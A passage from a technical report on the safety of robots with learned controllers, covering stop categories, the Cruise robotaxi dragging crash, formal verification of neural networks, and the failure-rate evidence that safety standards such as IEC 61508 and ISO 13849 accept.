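so a lean of 2 degrees becomes about 27 degrees after one second. A real robot would fall sooner, because its knees fold when the motors lose power. A drone hovering at 20 metres would hit the ground after two seconds at about 70 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. A car whose motor lost power would not fall, but it might come to rest in a traffic lane, where another vehicle could hit it or an ambulance could get stuck behind it.

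A command can also be harmless to refuse but dangerous to interrupt. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a physical action midway can create its own risks, and recommends that engineers define in advance how a robot should exit each action, then test this by withdrawing its permission at random moments. A yes-or-no check before the action, such as Green's, does not determine what a humanoid should do if the answer changes while it has one foot on a stair.

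### Digit and the draft standard for balancing robots

Agility's Digit has a category 1 stop. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the motors keep power while the robot slows down and lose it afterwards. Digit also has an emergency stop button, a protected way to send safety messages between its parts, and a separate safety controller that meets performance level d, the second-highest of five grades.

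A category 1 stop lets a robot stay on its feet while it slows down, but the balance software must work throughout the stop. A two-legged robot must also reach a posture it can hold without power before the power goes off. If a fault in the balance software caused the stop, a controlled stop like this may be impossible. The cart's brakes, by contrast, work even when everything else has failed. The difference matters even more for a robot such as Figure's, which balances with a learned controller, because a trusted stop would need either that controller or a second one that could take over in mid-step.

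Existing standards don't fully cover industrial robots that balance actively. BSI, the British standards body, says the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, and the main standard for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around. A standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. Agility proposed a new standard, ISO 25785-1, and work on it began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Novanta sells robot components and belongs to the standard's working group.

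ISO lists the text as a committee draft under review, so its requirements could still change. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they have legs or wheels. A manufacturer can already certify the electronics that trigger Digit's stop, but there is no finished international standard for showing that a balancing robot is safe once the stop begins.

### The Cruise robotaxi that moved again

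A vehicle can reach a safe state and then leave it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash. The taxi slowed slightly just before it hit her, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped. It should have stayed there, but it moved again and dragged her 20 feet.

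Instead, the software classified the frontal impact as a side collision and started pulling over to the kerb. The taxi moved about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour, with the woman underneath. A camera on its left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track her. It had also calculated the taxi's position incorrectly, so it did not detect that the taxi was already in the lane beside the kerb. The woman survived with severe injuries.

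Pulling over was itself a safety function. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that it was meant to bring the taxi into a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable state that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise's software had at least two such states. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a Collision Detection Subsystem that decided after an impact whether to pull over or stay put. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the description that NHTSA quotes, the subsystem could make the wrong choice after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the vehicle's path.

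The crash shows that the choice of safe state can depend on the state estimate. Stopping in place is best if someone is under the car, but pulling over may be best if the car is blocking a fast road. A car that can't detect which situation it is in may choose the wrong safe state, even if it carries out the manoeuvre without error.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points to a simpler rule that would have avoided the dragging, which is to wait after a crash with a pedestrian until a person confirms remotely that it is safe to move. Cruise's remote assistance team might have been able to do this, since *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* reports that the team seems to have known of the dragging almost immediately. To be reliable, the rule would have to apply after every collision, because the software may fail to recognise that the car has hit a pedestrian. The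 car would still need to detect the collision, but it would not need to classify it correctly. Cars would block roads more often after minor bumps. A warehouse can easily accept such stops, and the Sant'Anna rover already waits for a person after an emergency stop.

### Staged stops and controlled descent

Engineers have two main ways to bring a machine to a safe state when they cannot simply cut its power. One is a staged stop, which takes the machine through several conditions, each safer than the last. The cart might slow down when a person is 3 metres away, brake with its motors when she is closer, and let the springs clamp the wheels if the motors do not slow it enough. The guarantee holds if the last stage works without the earlier ones and starts while there is still enough room to stop. If the springs can stop the cart from 1.5 metres a second within 60 centimetres, including the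 distance it travels while detecting that the motors have failed, the cart has to trigger them while at least 60 centimetres are left.

A walking robot can use the same idea, but it needs far more room. Suppose a humanoid 1.75 metres tall takes two seconds to stop, kneel and switch off its motors. A worker walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers 3.2 metres in that time. If she must stay out of reach of a fall until it has finished, it has to begin when she is at least

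$$3.2+1.75=4.95\ \text{m}$$

away. With that margin, even a robot that collapses halfway through the stop does not land on her, provided it falls where it stands and detects her in time. The guarantee then comes from distance and no longer depends on the balance software. It disappears when the robot and the worker have to share a workbench.

In a controlled descent, the machine uses its remaining power to come down gently. A drone can land and a humanoid can kneel. This greatly reduces the harm from many faults, such as a lost radio link or a crashed planner, but it lowers the failure rate without eliminating it, because the descent needs working motors, a working controller and some battery charge. A drone descending from 20 metres at 2 metres a second needs all three for ten seconds. It also needs a clear place to land, and its cameras may miss a person standing there.

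A backup battery and a second controller make failure during the descent less likely. A mechanical solution can remove the dependence on power. For example, a humanoid upper body on a wide, heavy wheeled base stays upright when its motors lose power, so engineers can use an ordinary category 0 or category 1 stop. However, such a robot can't climb stairs, and climbing stairs is one of the main reasons for giving a robot legs.

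## What can be proved about hand-written and learned controllers

The third premise was that engineers can verify a deterministic layer to a standard that a learned one cannot meet. The strictest standard is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or model has a stated property. Engineers can prove many properties of small hand-written controllers, and since 2017 they have also proved some properties of neural networks.

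### Two proofs that the cart stops

In model checking, a computer searches every state that a model can reach for one that breaks a rule. Here the rule is that the gap between the cart and the worker, who is standing still, must never reach zero. A small model of the cart divides the aisle into cells of 3 centimetres and time into steps of a tenth of a second. Full speed is 5 cells per step, or 1.5 metres a second, and each step of braking lowers the speed by one cell per step. At every step, a stop controller reads the gap. If the gap is above a threshold, the learned model may speed up by one, hold its speed or slow down by one. Otherwise the cart brakes.

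Braking from full speed takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells, so an engineer might set the threshold at 10. With gaps of up to 100 cells and six possible speeds, there are at most 606 states. A computer can search them almost instantly, and it finds a collision. At 11 cells the cart may hold full speed and move 5 cells, which leaves 6. It then brakes and moves 4 cells, brakes again, and hits the worker while trying to move 3 more. The tool outputs this sequence of steps, so the engineer can see what went wrong. With a threshold of 15, there are no collisions.

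Deductive proof gets the same result by argument. The engineer looks for an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. If $g$ is the gap and $v$ the speed, braking to a stop takes $v(v-1)/2$ cells, so a suitable invariant is

$$g\ge 1+\frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

If the cart brakes, its speed drops to $v-1$ and it moves that many cells, which leaves a gap of at least

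$$1+\frac{v(v-1)}{2}-(v-1)=1+\frac{(v-1)(v-2)}{2}$$

That is the same statement for the new speed. The cart doesn't brake only if the gap is at least 16 cells. It then moves at most 5, so at least 11 remain, which is what the invariant requires at full speed. The gap therefore never reaches zero.

This argument holds for an aisle of any length and gives a threshold of $V(V+1)/2$ for any top speed $V$. Model checking needs a new search for each case, and the searches grow quickly. With five people in the aisle, each at any of 101 distances, the model has about 63 billion states. Deductive proof avoids the search but needs someone to find the invariant. A proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, published in 2009, covered about 8,700 lines of C and took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools.

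Both proofs allow the learned model to pick any of three options, so they hold for a network of any size, including one that gives different answers to the same input.

Both proofs also assume that the scanner reports the right gap, the brakes always work equally well, the worker stands still and the program matches the model. The Safe-ROS proofs made similar assumptions. An engineer can relax some of them by extending the model. For example, suppose a scan can get lost and the controller then reuses the previous one. The threshold of 15 would fail, because the cart can read a gap of 16 cells, miss the reading at 11 and continue at full speed to 6. A threshold of 20 is enough if the cart never loses two scans in a row. If it can lose any number in a row, no useful threshold works, and the controller has to brake whenever a scan is missing. But searching the model cannot show how often the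 real scanner loses a scan or whether the brake pads are worn.

### Proofs about chance

A probabilistic model checker calculates how likely a failure is. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which some steps are free choices and others have known odds. The highest possible chance of a collision from state $s$ is

$$P(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,P(s')$$

where $a$ is the learned model's choice and $p$ the probability that the next state is $s'$. Suppose the cart is 31 cells from the worker at full speed, the scanner misses her at each step with a probability of 0.1, independently each time, and the cart brakes from the first detection onwards. Whatever the learned model chooses, the scanner gets at least five chances to detect her in time, so the chance of a collision is at most $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. This depends entirely on the misses being independent, which they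 often aren't.

*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) uses this kind of model to design a safety controller. Its example is a welding cell at a UK company, where an operator and a robot arm share a workbench and the arm carries parts to a spot welder. In the model, a hazard can be inactive, active, under control or an accident, and a faulty sensor can miss it. If a person gets too close to the active welder and nothing responds in time, the model gives a 0.2 chance of an accident.

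Gleirscher and Calinescu's model leaves open how the safety controller responds to a hazard. For example, the controller could stop the arm, limit its force or switch off the welder. The model checker PRISM searches for a set of responses that meets the safety requirements and does best on another measure, such as productivity. The resulting controller is deterministic, but PRISM selects it with a probabilistic calculation, so its guarantee depends on figures, such as the 0.2, that people have to supply.

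*Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023) describes a planning method that doesn't use probabilities. Engineers list what else might happen when the robot attempts each action, and the software produces a plan that stays safe for every listed outcome. According to the paper, model checking a robot's decisions is often impractical in realistic environments because so many outcomes are possible. Using a list keeps the problem manageable, but the guarantee doesn't cover outcomes the engineers left out.

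### How to prove something about a neural network

Suppose a small network sets the cart's speed $y$ in metres a second. Its inputs are $a$, a score for how clear the aisle is, and $b$, a score for how near the closest obstacle is, both between 0 and 1. A negative speed means reversing. The network is

$$y=\text{ReLU}(2a-b)-\text{ReLU}(a+b)$$

where ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The engineers want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Trying many values of $a$ and $b$ would not prove it, because there are always other values in between.

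*Interval arithmetic* works with ranges instead of single values. Since $2a-b$ lies between −1 and 2, the first term lies between 0 and 2. The second term also lies between 0 and 2, so $y$ lies between −2 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the limit. In fact, $y$ cannot reach the upper bound of 2, because that would require both the largest first term, which needs $a=1$, and the smallest second term, which needs $a=0$.

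Splitting on the sign of $2a-b$ removes the problem. If $2a-b$ is positive or zero, both ReLUs pass their inputs through and $y=a-2b$, which is at most 1. If $2a-b$ is negative, the first ReLU outputs zero and $y=-(a+b)$, which is at most 0. So $y$ is at most 1, and the limit of 1.5 holds. The true range is −1.5 to 1.

This network needed only one split, because $a+b$ is never negative. Each ReLU whose input can have either sign doubles the number of cases, so 300 of them can produce $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

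Many networks are easier than the worst case, and current tools avoid most of the splitting by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For inputs from −1 to 2, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is never above $\tfrac23(x+1)$. This gives

$$y\le\tfrac23(2a-b+1)-(a+b)=\frac{a-5b+2}{3}\le 1$$

in one calculation, without any splitting. For the lower end, a tool can use any line $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and it searches for the best slope. Here $\alpha=\tfrac12$ gives $y\ge-1.5b\ge-1.5$, which is exact. In a network with many layers the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up, so the tool has to split some neurons after all.

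### What the tools can solve

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a tool that splits a ReLU only when it has to. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid another. Each network has five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers set during training. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

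The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main problem sets. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 main sets, with 3,373 questions and time limits ranging from 20 seconds to an average of 20 minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions, or 94%. It settled 1,182 of these by finding a counterexample, an input for which the network breaks the rule.

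The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five sets. The last four mostly concern whether a slight change to an image can change the network's answer.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
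| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The vision transformers were harder to verify than VGG-16, the largest network, even though they have about 2,000 times fewer parameters. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow only one pixel to change, which leaves little to check. In the transformer questions, every pixel may change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The developers made the two transformers unusually shallow and narrow so that the tools could handle them, and both classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Vision-language-action models use far larger transformers.

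Developers can train a network so that its behavior is easier to prove, but this may make it less accurate. One image classifier in the competition classified 84% of test images correctly, and the tool could prove the answer for 66% under changes of up to 2/255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified 57% correctly, and the answer could be proved for 35%.

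High accuracy is weak evidence of this property, as the traffic sign networks show. Two of the three recognise more than 95% of German signs in ordinary tests, but no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

### When the proof is wrong

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one from the winner. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, far more than any other tool. This may be a real advance, but the problem set could hardly expose a false proof because it contains almost no known counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties even though an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, wrote it in two months. The organisers eventually want each tool to output its proof in a form that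 a separate program can check, which would make it much less important who or what wrote the tool.

Rounding can also break a proof that is mathematically correct. Suppose a network computes the nearness of an obstacle as

$$y=(a+10^{20})-10^{20}$$

and the cart brakes if $y$ is above 0.5. In exact arithmetic $y=a$, so an engineer can prove that the cart brakes whenever $a$ is above 0.5. But because of the rounding described earlier, a 64-bit program always gets zero, so the cart never brakes. This network is contrived, but Dániel Zombori and colleagues used the same kind of trick in 2021 to make a real verifier certify a network that was not safe.

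In ordinary networks, rounding errors are tiny and matter only near a limit. The competition counts a counterexample against a tool that claimed a proof only if it breaks the rule in a fixed version of the software that runs the network. A tool whose counterexample misses by up to 0.0001 still gets its points. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline verdicts repeatable but not necessarily valid on other software. An engineer can avoid borderline cases by proving a stricter limit, say 1.49 instead of 1.5 metres a second, as long as the margin exceeds the largest rounding error. Some tools also allow for rounding in the proof itself. PyRAT, which came third, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

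### Proving the network and the machine together

A proof that the cart stops in time has to cover the whole loop, in which the network sets a speed, the cart moves, and the network receives a new distance. A limit on the network's output is not enough by itself. Verification tools start with a set of possible states, bound every command the network could give in them, calculate which states the cart could reach, and repeat from there.

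Errors grow quickly if the tool does not track how the command depends on the state. For example, suppose the one-neuron network from earlier, $v=\max(0,\ 0.5d-0.4)$, is updated ten times a second and controls a cart that starts between 2.0 and 2.2 metres from a standing worker. The cart's initial speed is between 0.6 and 0.7 metres a second. A simple tool combines the smallest distance with the highest speed and the largest distance with the lowest, so its next range is 1.93 to 2.14 metres, a centimetre wider than before. The higher speed actually occurs at the larger distance, so the next distance is $0.95d+0.04$ and the range shrinks to 19 centimetres. The real cart never comes within 0.8 metres of the worker, but after 49 updates the simple tool's range includes a collision. Practical tools therefore use shapes that encode how each command depends on the state.

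Sasaki and colleagues compared four such tools on 12 problems. The controllers had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table shows how long three of the tools took on some of the problems. The fourth, immrax, handled fewer problems and used a different model of timing.

| Problem | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car for 5 s | 5 of 20 neurons | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
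| Drive around an obstacle for 6 s, ordinary training | 2 of 64 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| The same, trained for robustness | 2 of 64 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height within 5 s | 3 of 64 | 33 s | 58 min | Not proved |
| Keep a docking spacecraft below a speed limit for 40 s | 2 of 256 | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

The first two problems resemble the cart's task, so it is feasible to prove that a small learned controller will keep its distance. The third row shows that training can matter as much as size. The two obstacle-avoiding networks have the same layout, but the developers trained the second on sets of nearby states instead of single states, and CORA proved it safe 180 times faster than the first.

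The spacecraft has simple physics, and simulations suggest that it obeys the rule. But its speed limit rises with its distance from the docking target, just as the cart's limit rises with its distance from a worker. In two dimensions, calculating both speed and distance requires square roots, and none of the tools can yet handle the combination. The list of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster on some of them.

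Whether a controller passes verification can depend on how the tool models timing. In one problem, a network balances a pendulum and updates its command 20 times a second. Three tools proved that it brings the pendulum into the required range in time, but Immrax, which models the network as responding continuously, found a violation. Frequent updates also make proofs harder because small errors accumulate with each one. A controller that balances a pole on a cart updates 50 times a second, or 500 times in ten seconds, and CORA succeeded only after shrinking the range of starting states to 40% of its original width in each dimension. Figure's learned controller would make 500 updates in half a second.

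These proofs cover a few seconds from a narrow range of starting states. The obstacle-avoiding robot, for example, starts at rest within a square 0.2 units wide, facing a fixed direction. A warehouse needs a guarantee for a whole shift, which an invariant can provide, as it did for the stop controller. One set of problems in VNN-COMP applies this idea to learned safety certificates, which are networks that do the job of a barrier function. The tool has to show that every state the certificate accepts is safe and that the machine can never leave the accepted states. α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 cases and found counterexamples for the other six. These networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the machines have at most six state variables.

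### No formula for a worker

A proof needs a precise statement of what must be true. For the stop controller, the statement is that the gap must be above zero. For a network that receives camera images, the engineers would like to prove that the cart stops whenever a person is in its path, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a person, which is why they need the network.

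The usual substitute is to prove that small changes to one image don't change the answer. This covers some sensor noise, but the worker may look quite different a second later. In the competition's MetaRoom set, the changes are those that a moving camera would cause, which is closer to what a robot needs. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, while the warehouse cart rolls 75 millimetres between two updates of its tracking controller.

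Another approach puts a second network, the *generator*, in front of the camera network to turn a few numbers into an artificial image. In one problem set, the generator produces the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. One input sets the distance to that vehicle, and four others vary the surroundings. α,β-CROWN has to prove that the camera network estimates the distance correctly for every image the generator can produce from inputs within given ranges. Having five inputs instead of thousands makes the problem manageable, and the tool settled 20 of 21 cases, eight with a proof and 12 with a counterexample. In a similar set, where a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, it proved 59 of 60 properties and refuted the other.

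These results apply only to images that the generator can produce. If its developers trained it on photographs of workers walking upright, a proof would not cover a worker crouching to pick up a dropped box. Developers need to test whether the artificial images resemble real ones closely enough.

Language instructions raise a similar problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a claim about every possible input to a language model can be proved only if a compact rule describes those inputs. Otherwise, a tool with access only to the model's answers must, in the worst case, try every input. A vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments allows about $6\times10^{44}$ instructions that are ten units long. A warehouse could avoid this problem by accepting only instructions of the form "take bin X to station Y", but it would then lose much of the reason for using a language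 model.

### How far current robot models are from a proof

Engineers can currently prove that a machine with a learned controller is safe if the controller has up to about 1,000 neurons and a dozen inputs, such as distances, angles and speeds, and if they have good equations for how the machine moves. Even then, some controllers of that size can't be verified with any existing tool. When engineers analyze a network without its machine, they can sometimes handle millions of parameters, but the properties they can prove are much narrower.

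Vision-language-action models are far outside both limits. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, 50 times as many as VGG-16 and half a million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. If a model refines its movements in several steps, as π0.5 does, a proof would also have to cover every step. Faster tools would help with the size, but a proof would still need a definition of a person in the cart's path.

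The third premise is therefore right about the comparison that matters most for the warehouse cart, between a short stop program and a large model that interprets camera images, but wrong as a general rule about hand-written and learned software. A learned distance controller with 100 neurons is easier to prove safe than a navigation package that runs on ROS 2 and Linux. Figure replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code with a network. That code was more than 12 times as long as the verified part of seL4, so verifying it would also have taken a great deal of work.

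## Failure rates, testing and what safety standards accept

Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will recognise the worker in camera images, so its developers have to rely on tests, which give a failure rate rather than certainty. If a low enough rate is acceptable, a learned component could in principle qualify, just as a deterministic one could. The third premise would then depend on which of the two can produce evidence that its failure rate is low enough.

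### Standards already allow some failures

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The limit is a probability of failure per use for functions needed at most once a year, and a failure rate per hour for those needed more often. Machine builders more commonly use ISO 13849, which has five performance levels, from a to e, all defined by hourly rates.

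| IEC 61508 | Failures per use, if rarely needed | Dangerous failures per million hours, otherwise | Nearest ISO 13849 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 to 10 | b and c |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.1 to 1 | d |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 | e |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 to 0.01 | None |

The standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, would cover the warehouse cart. It requires the function that detects people to meet performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

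Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues (2020) argue from these limits in *The Safe and Effective Application of Probabilistic Techniques in Safety-Critical Systems* that safety-critical software may use randomness. Some randomised algorithms have a *concentration bound*, a proven upper limit on the probability that the result will be far from its average. They say such an algorithm complies if that probability is below what the standard allows.

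Their first example is quicksort, which sorts a list by picking one element, comparing all the others with it, and then doing the same to the smaller and the larger ones. A list of 100 elements can need 4,950 comparisons if every pick is the smallest or largest one left. If the program picks at random, the average is 648 for any list. To keep the chance of an overrun below $\delta$, the designer must allow time for about

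$$N=648\left(1+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{14.07}\right)$$

comparisons. For a chance of 1 in 1,000, that is 966, a fifth of the worst case. For 1 in 10,000, the paper gives 1,007, but its own formula gives 1,072.

These chances are per use, for functions that are rarely needed. Suppose the cart sorts 100 obstacle distances 20 times a second, or 72,000 times an hour. To keep overruns below one per million hours, each sort's chance of overrunning must be below about 1 in 70 billion. The formula then gives about 1,800 comparisons, little more than a third of the worst case. But the formula leaves out a correction that vanishes only for very long lists, so a certifier could reasonably ask for a stricter proof that covers lists of 100 elements.

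In a second example, processor cores take waiting jobs from one another at random. The task contains 150 milliseconds of work and must finish within 68 milliseconds. It needs 7 cores if the permitted chance of missing that deadline is 1 in 10, and 16 cores if it is 1 in 100. Agrawal and colleagues ran six benchmark programs 100 times on each number of cores from 1 to 16, and no run exceeded the bound.

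The guarantee depends on the draws staying random, so developers who fixed the seed to make the sorting program functionally deterministic would lose it.

### Faults with no failure rate of their own

Agrawal and colleagues' argument is sound for sorting but does not apply to a camera network. They assume the worst about the processor and the surroundings, so the only randomness in their calculation comes from the program's own random draws. They chose this approach because it is difficult to get certifiers to accept a probabilistic model of the surroundings. A camera network's mistakes depend on what is in front of the camera, so any failure rate for it requires such a model.

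Safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic faults. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will wear out, but a laboratory can run a thousand relays and count the failures to estimate a failure rate. A systematic fault is a mistake in the design, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. It causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur, so its failure rate depends on how often they occur. Suppose the cart's detector never recognises a worker in dark overalls. It will seem very reliable in a warehouse where only one encounter in 100,000 involves dark overalls, but if the next customer issues them as a uniform, it will miss every worker there.

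IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 therefore apply their numerical targets to random hardware failures and set requirements for how software is developed. For each SIL, IEC 61508 recommends techniques such as coding rules, reviews and increasingly thorough tests. ISO 13849 pairs each stage of software design with a stage of checking. A SIL 2 label on the cart's stop program means that the hardware meets the numerical target and that the developers followed a process thought strict enough to go with it. It does not mean that anyone has measured the code's failure rate. Agrawal and colleagues are right that the standards tolerate small probabilities of failure, but their sorting program would also have to go through this process.

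An assessor learns little about a neural network from many of the techniques that IEC 61508 recommends. From SIL 2 upwards, the standard highly recommends tests that execute every statement in the program. A network performs practically the same instructions on every image, so a test with a single photograph of an empty aisle can execute them all. Developers of ordinary software can also trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, but no particular number in a network fulfils the requirement to stop for people.

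Engineers can still assign a rate to a systematic fault if they specify where and how people will use the machine. The rate then applies to the machine in that setting, such as a cart in a particular warehouse. An annex to IEC 61508 does this for software with a long record of use, and its figures come from a short calculation.

### Three million hours without a failure

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Suppose the cart has run for $n$ hours without one. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

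$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the cart has to run for 3 million hours without one, which is 342 years of continuous operation for one robot. Each higher SIL multiplies the time by ten, so SIL 3 would take about 3,400 years. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the total needed to show fewer than one per million hours rises to about 4.7 million hours.

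A cart that meets the target can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is one per 2 million hours, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of running 3 million hours without a failure. If its rate is a tenth of the allowed rate, the chance is 74%.

The same difficulty applies to driverless cars. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that they are at least as safe as American drivers.

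Failure rates are calculated from tests in the same way for hand-written and learned software. Engineers usually don't need to rely on testing to establish the failure rate of a short program that stops the robot, because they can read and review the code and often prove what it does. For a large neural network that processes camera images, most of the evidence comes from test results.

### Four ways to shorten the test

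A fleet collects operating hours faster. If 1,000 carts each run 20 hours a day, they reach 3 million hours in 150 days. These hours can be added together only if every cart has the same software and sensors and someone records every failure. Recording every failure is hard because if a cart doesn't detect a worker and she jumps aside, the log may show an uneventful drive. The fleet must also have run in the same conditions the new customer will have. For example, carts that ran only from October to February were not tested with summer sun coming through a roof window.

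Engineers can also stage the dangerous moments. Suppose a worker steps out close to the cart once in 1,000 hours, and the cart can injure someone only then. To keep dangerous failures below one per million hours, the cart must fail in fewer than one in 1,000 such encounters, and 3,000 staged encounters without a failure are enough to show that. Engineers could run these trials in a few weeks on a test track with a moving dummy. But the result holds only if workers step out as rarely as assumed, the dummy behaves like a worker, and nobody has overlooked another way for the cart to hurt someone. If workers step out ten times as often, the same 3,000 trials show only that dangerous failures are below ten per million hours.

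Simulation is faster still. With 10,000 copies of the simulated warehouse running at ten times normal speed, 3 million hours take 30 hours. Simulation is very good at finding failures, but it is much weaker evidence that there are none, because it only measures how often the cart fails in the simulator. To relate this to the real cart, engineers might repeat 300 of the simulated encounters on a test track. If the results agree every time, the 95% upper bound on the rate of disagreement is $3/300$, or 1%. So however many hours the simulation runs, the real cart might still fail in one encounter out of 100 where the simulated cart succeeds.

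Conformal prediction can also turn test data into evidence. The safety margin set earlier from the largest of 999 measured errors was an example. With $n$ recorded encounters, the error in a new one from the same conditions exceeds the margin with a chance of at most

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The method doesn't assume anything about how the errors are distributed, and the detector can be a network of any size. An error limit of 1 in 1,000 might suit a detector that only slows the cart before a laser scanner makes the final stop. For a limit of one in a million, the engineers need 999,999 examples, so the method helps little where the standards are strictest.

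The limit is also an average over encounters and over the datasets the engineers might have collected. The detector could therefore fail with every worker in dark overalls and still meet the limit, provided such workers are rare enough. The limit holds only if new encounters resemble the recorded ones, so it does not cover the unfamiliar encounters that worry people most when a camera is installed in a new building.

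### Evidence for a model that keeps changing

Retraining changes the numbers in the network, which makes it a different function. A new version may start to detect people in dark overalls but miss people carrying boxes, whom the old version always detected. The old version's failure-free hours count towards the new version's 3 million only if the developers can argue that the new version is no worse anywhere. If they cannot, and they retrain every month, 1,000 carts collect 600,000 hours per version, and the best bound they can reach is five failures per million hours. That meets SIL 1 but not the requirement for the cart's detection of people. The margin from conformal prediction also needs new measurements after retraining, because the new network makes different errors.

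Changing one line of hand-written software can also introduce a fault. But engineers can often show which functions the change affects, whereas retraining usually changes the whole network at once.

With a separate safety layer, as in Simplex, developers can retrain the planner and keep using their evidence about the stop program, provided the new planner does not place greater demands on that program. For example, suppose the stop program fails once in 100,000 uses. If the old planner caused an emergency stop every ten hours, the stop program would fail once per million hours. With the same stop program, a new planner that drives closer to people and needs a stop every hour would raise the rate to ten failures per million hours.

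### Most standards ask for predictability

IEC 61508 lists predictable behaviour among the properties of a good software design, and it recommends designs that run in a fixed cycle or respond within a guaranteed maximum time. Such designs have deterministic timing in the sense used here. The standard does not require functional determinism by name. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to control systems in nuclear plants, SSG-39, explicitly calls for deterministic behaviour in safety systems and defines it much as engineers define functional determinism.

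The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, but the entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system. People sometimes cite the standard as a ban on AI, though a manufacturer may depart from such a recommendation if it documents its reasons and the assessor agrees. The greater obstacle is that the standard offers no method for showing that a neural network that processes camera images meets a SIL.

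The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, sets a required performance for safety functions such as speed limits and protective stops. Manufacturers use ISO 13849 or a related standard to show that they meet this requirement, so a learned component inside one of these functions faces the same obstacle. ISO 10218 is written for robot arms and the cells around them, so it would apply to an arm mounted on the cart more than to the cart itself. ISO 25785-1, the standard for robots that balance actively, has not yet been published.

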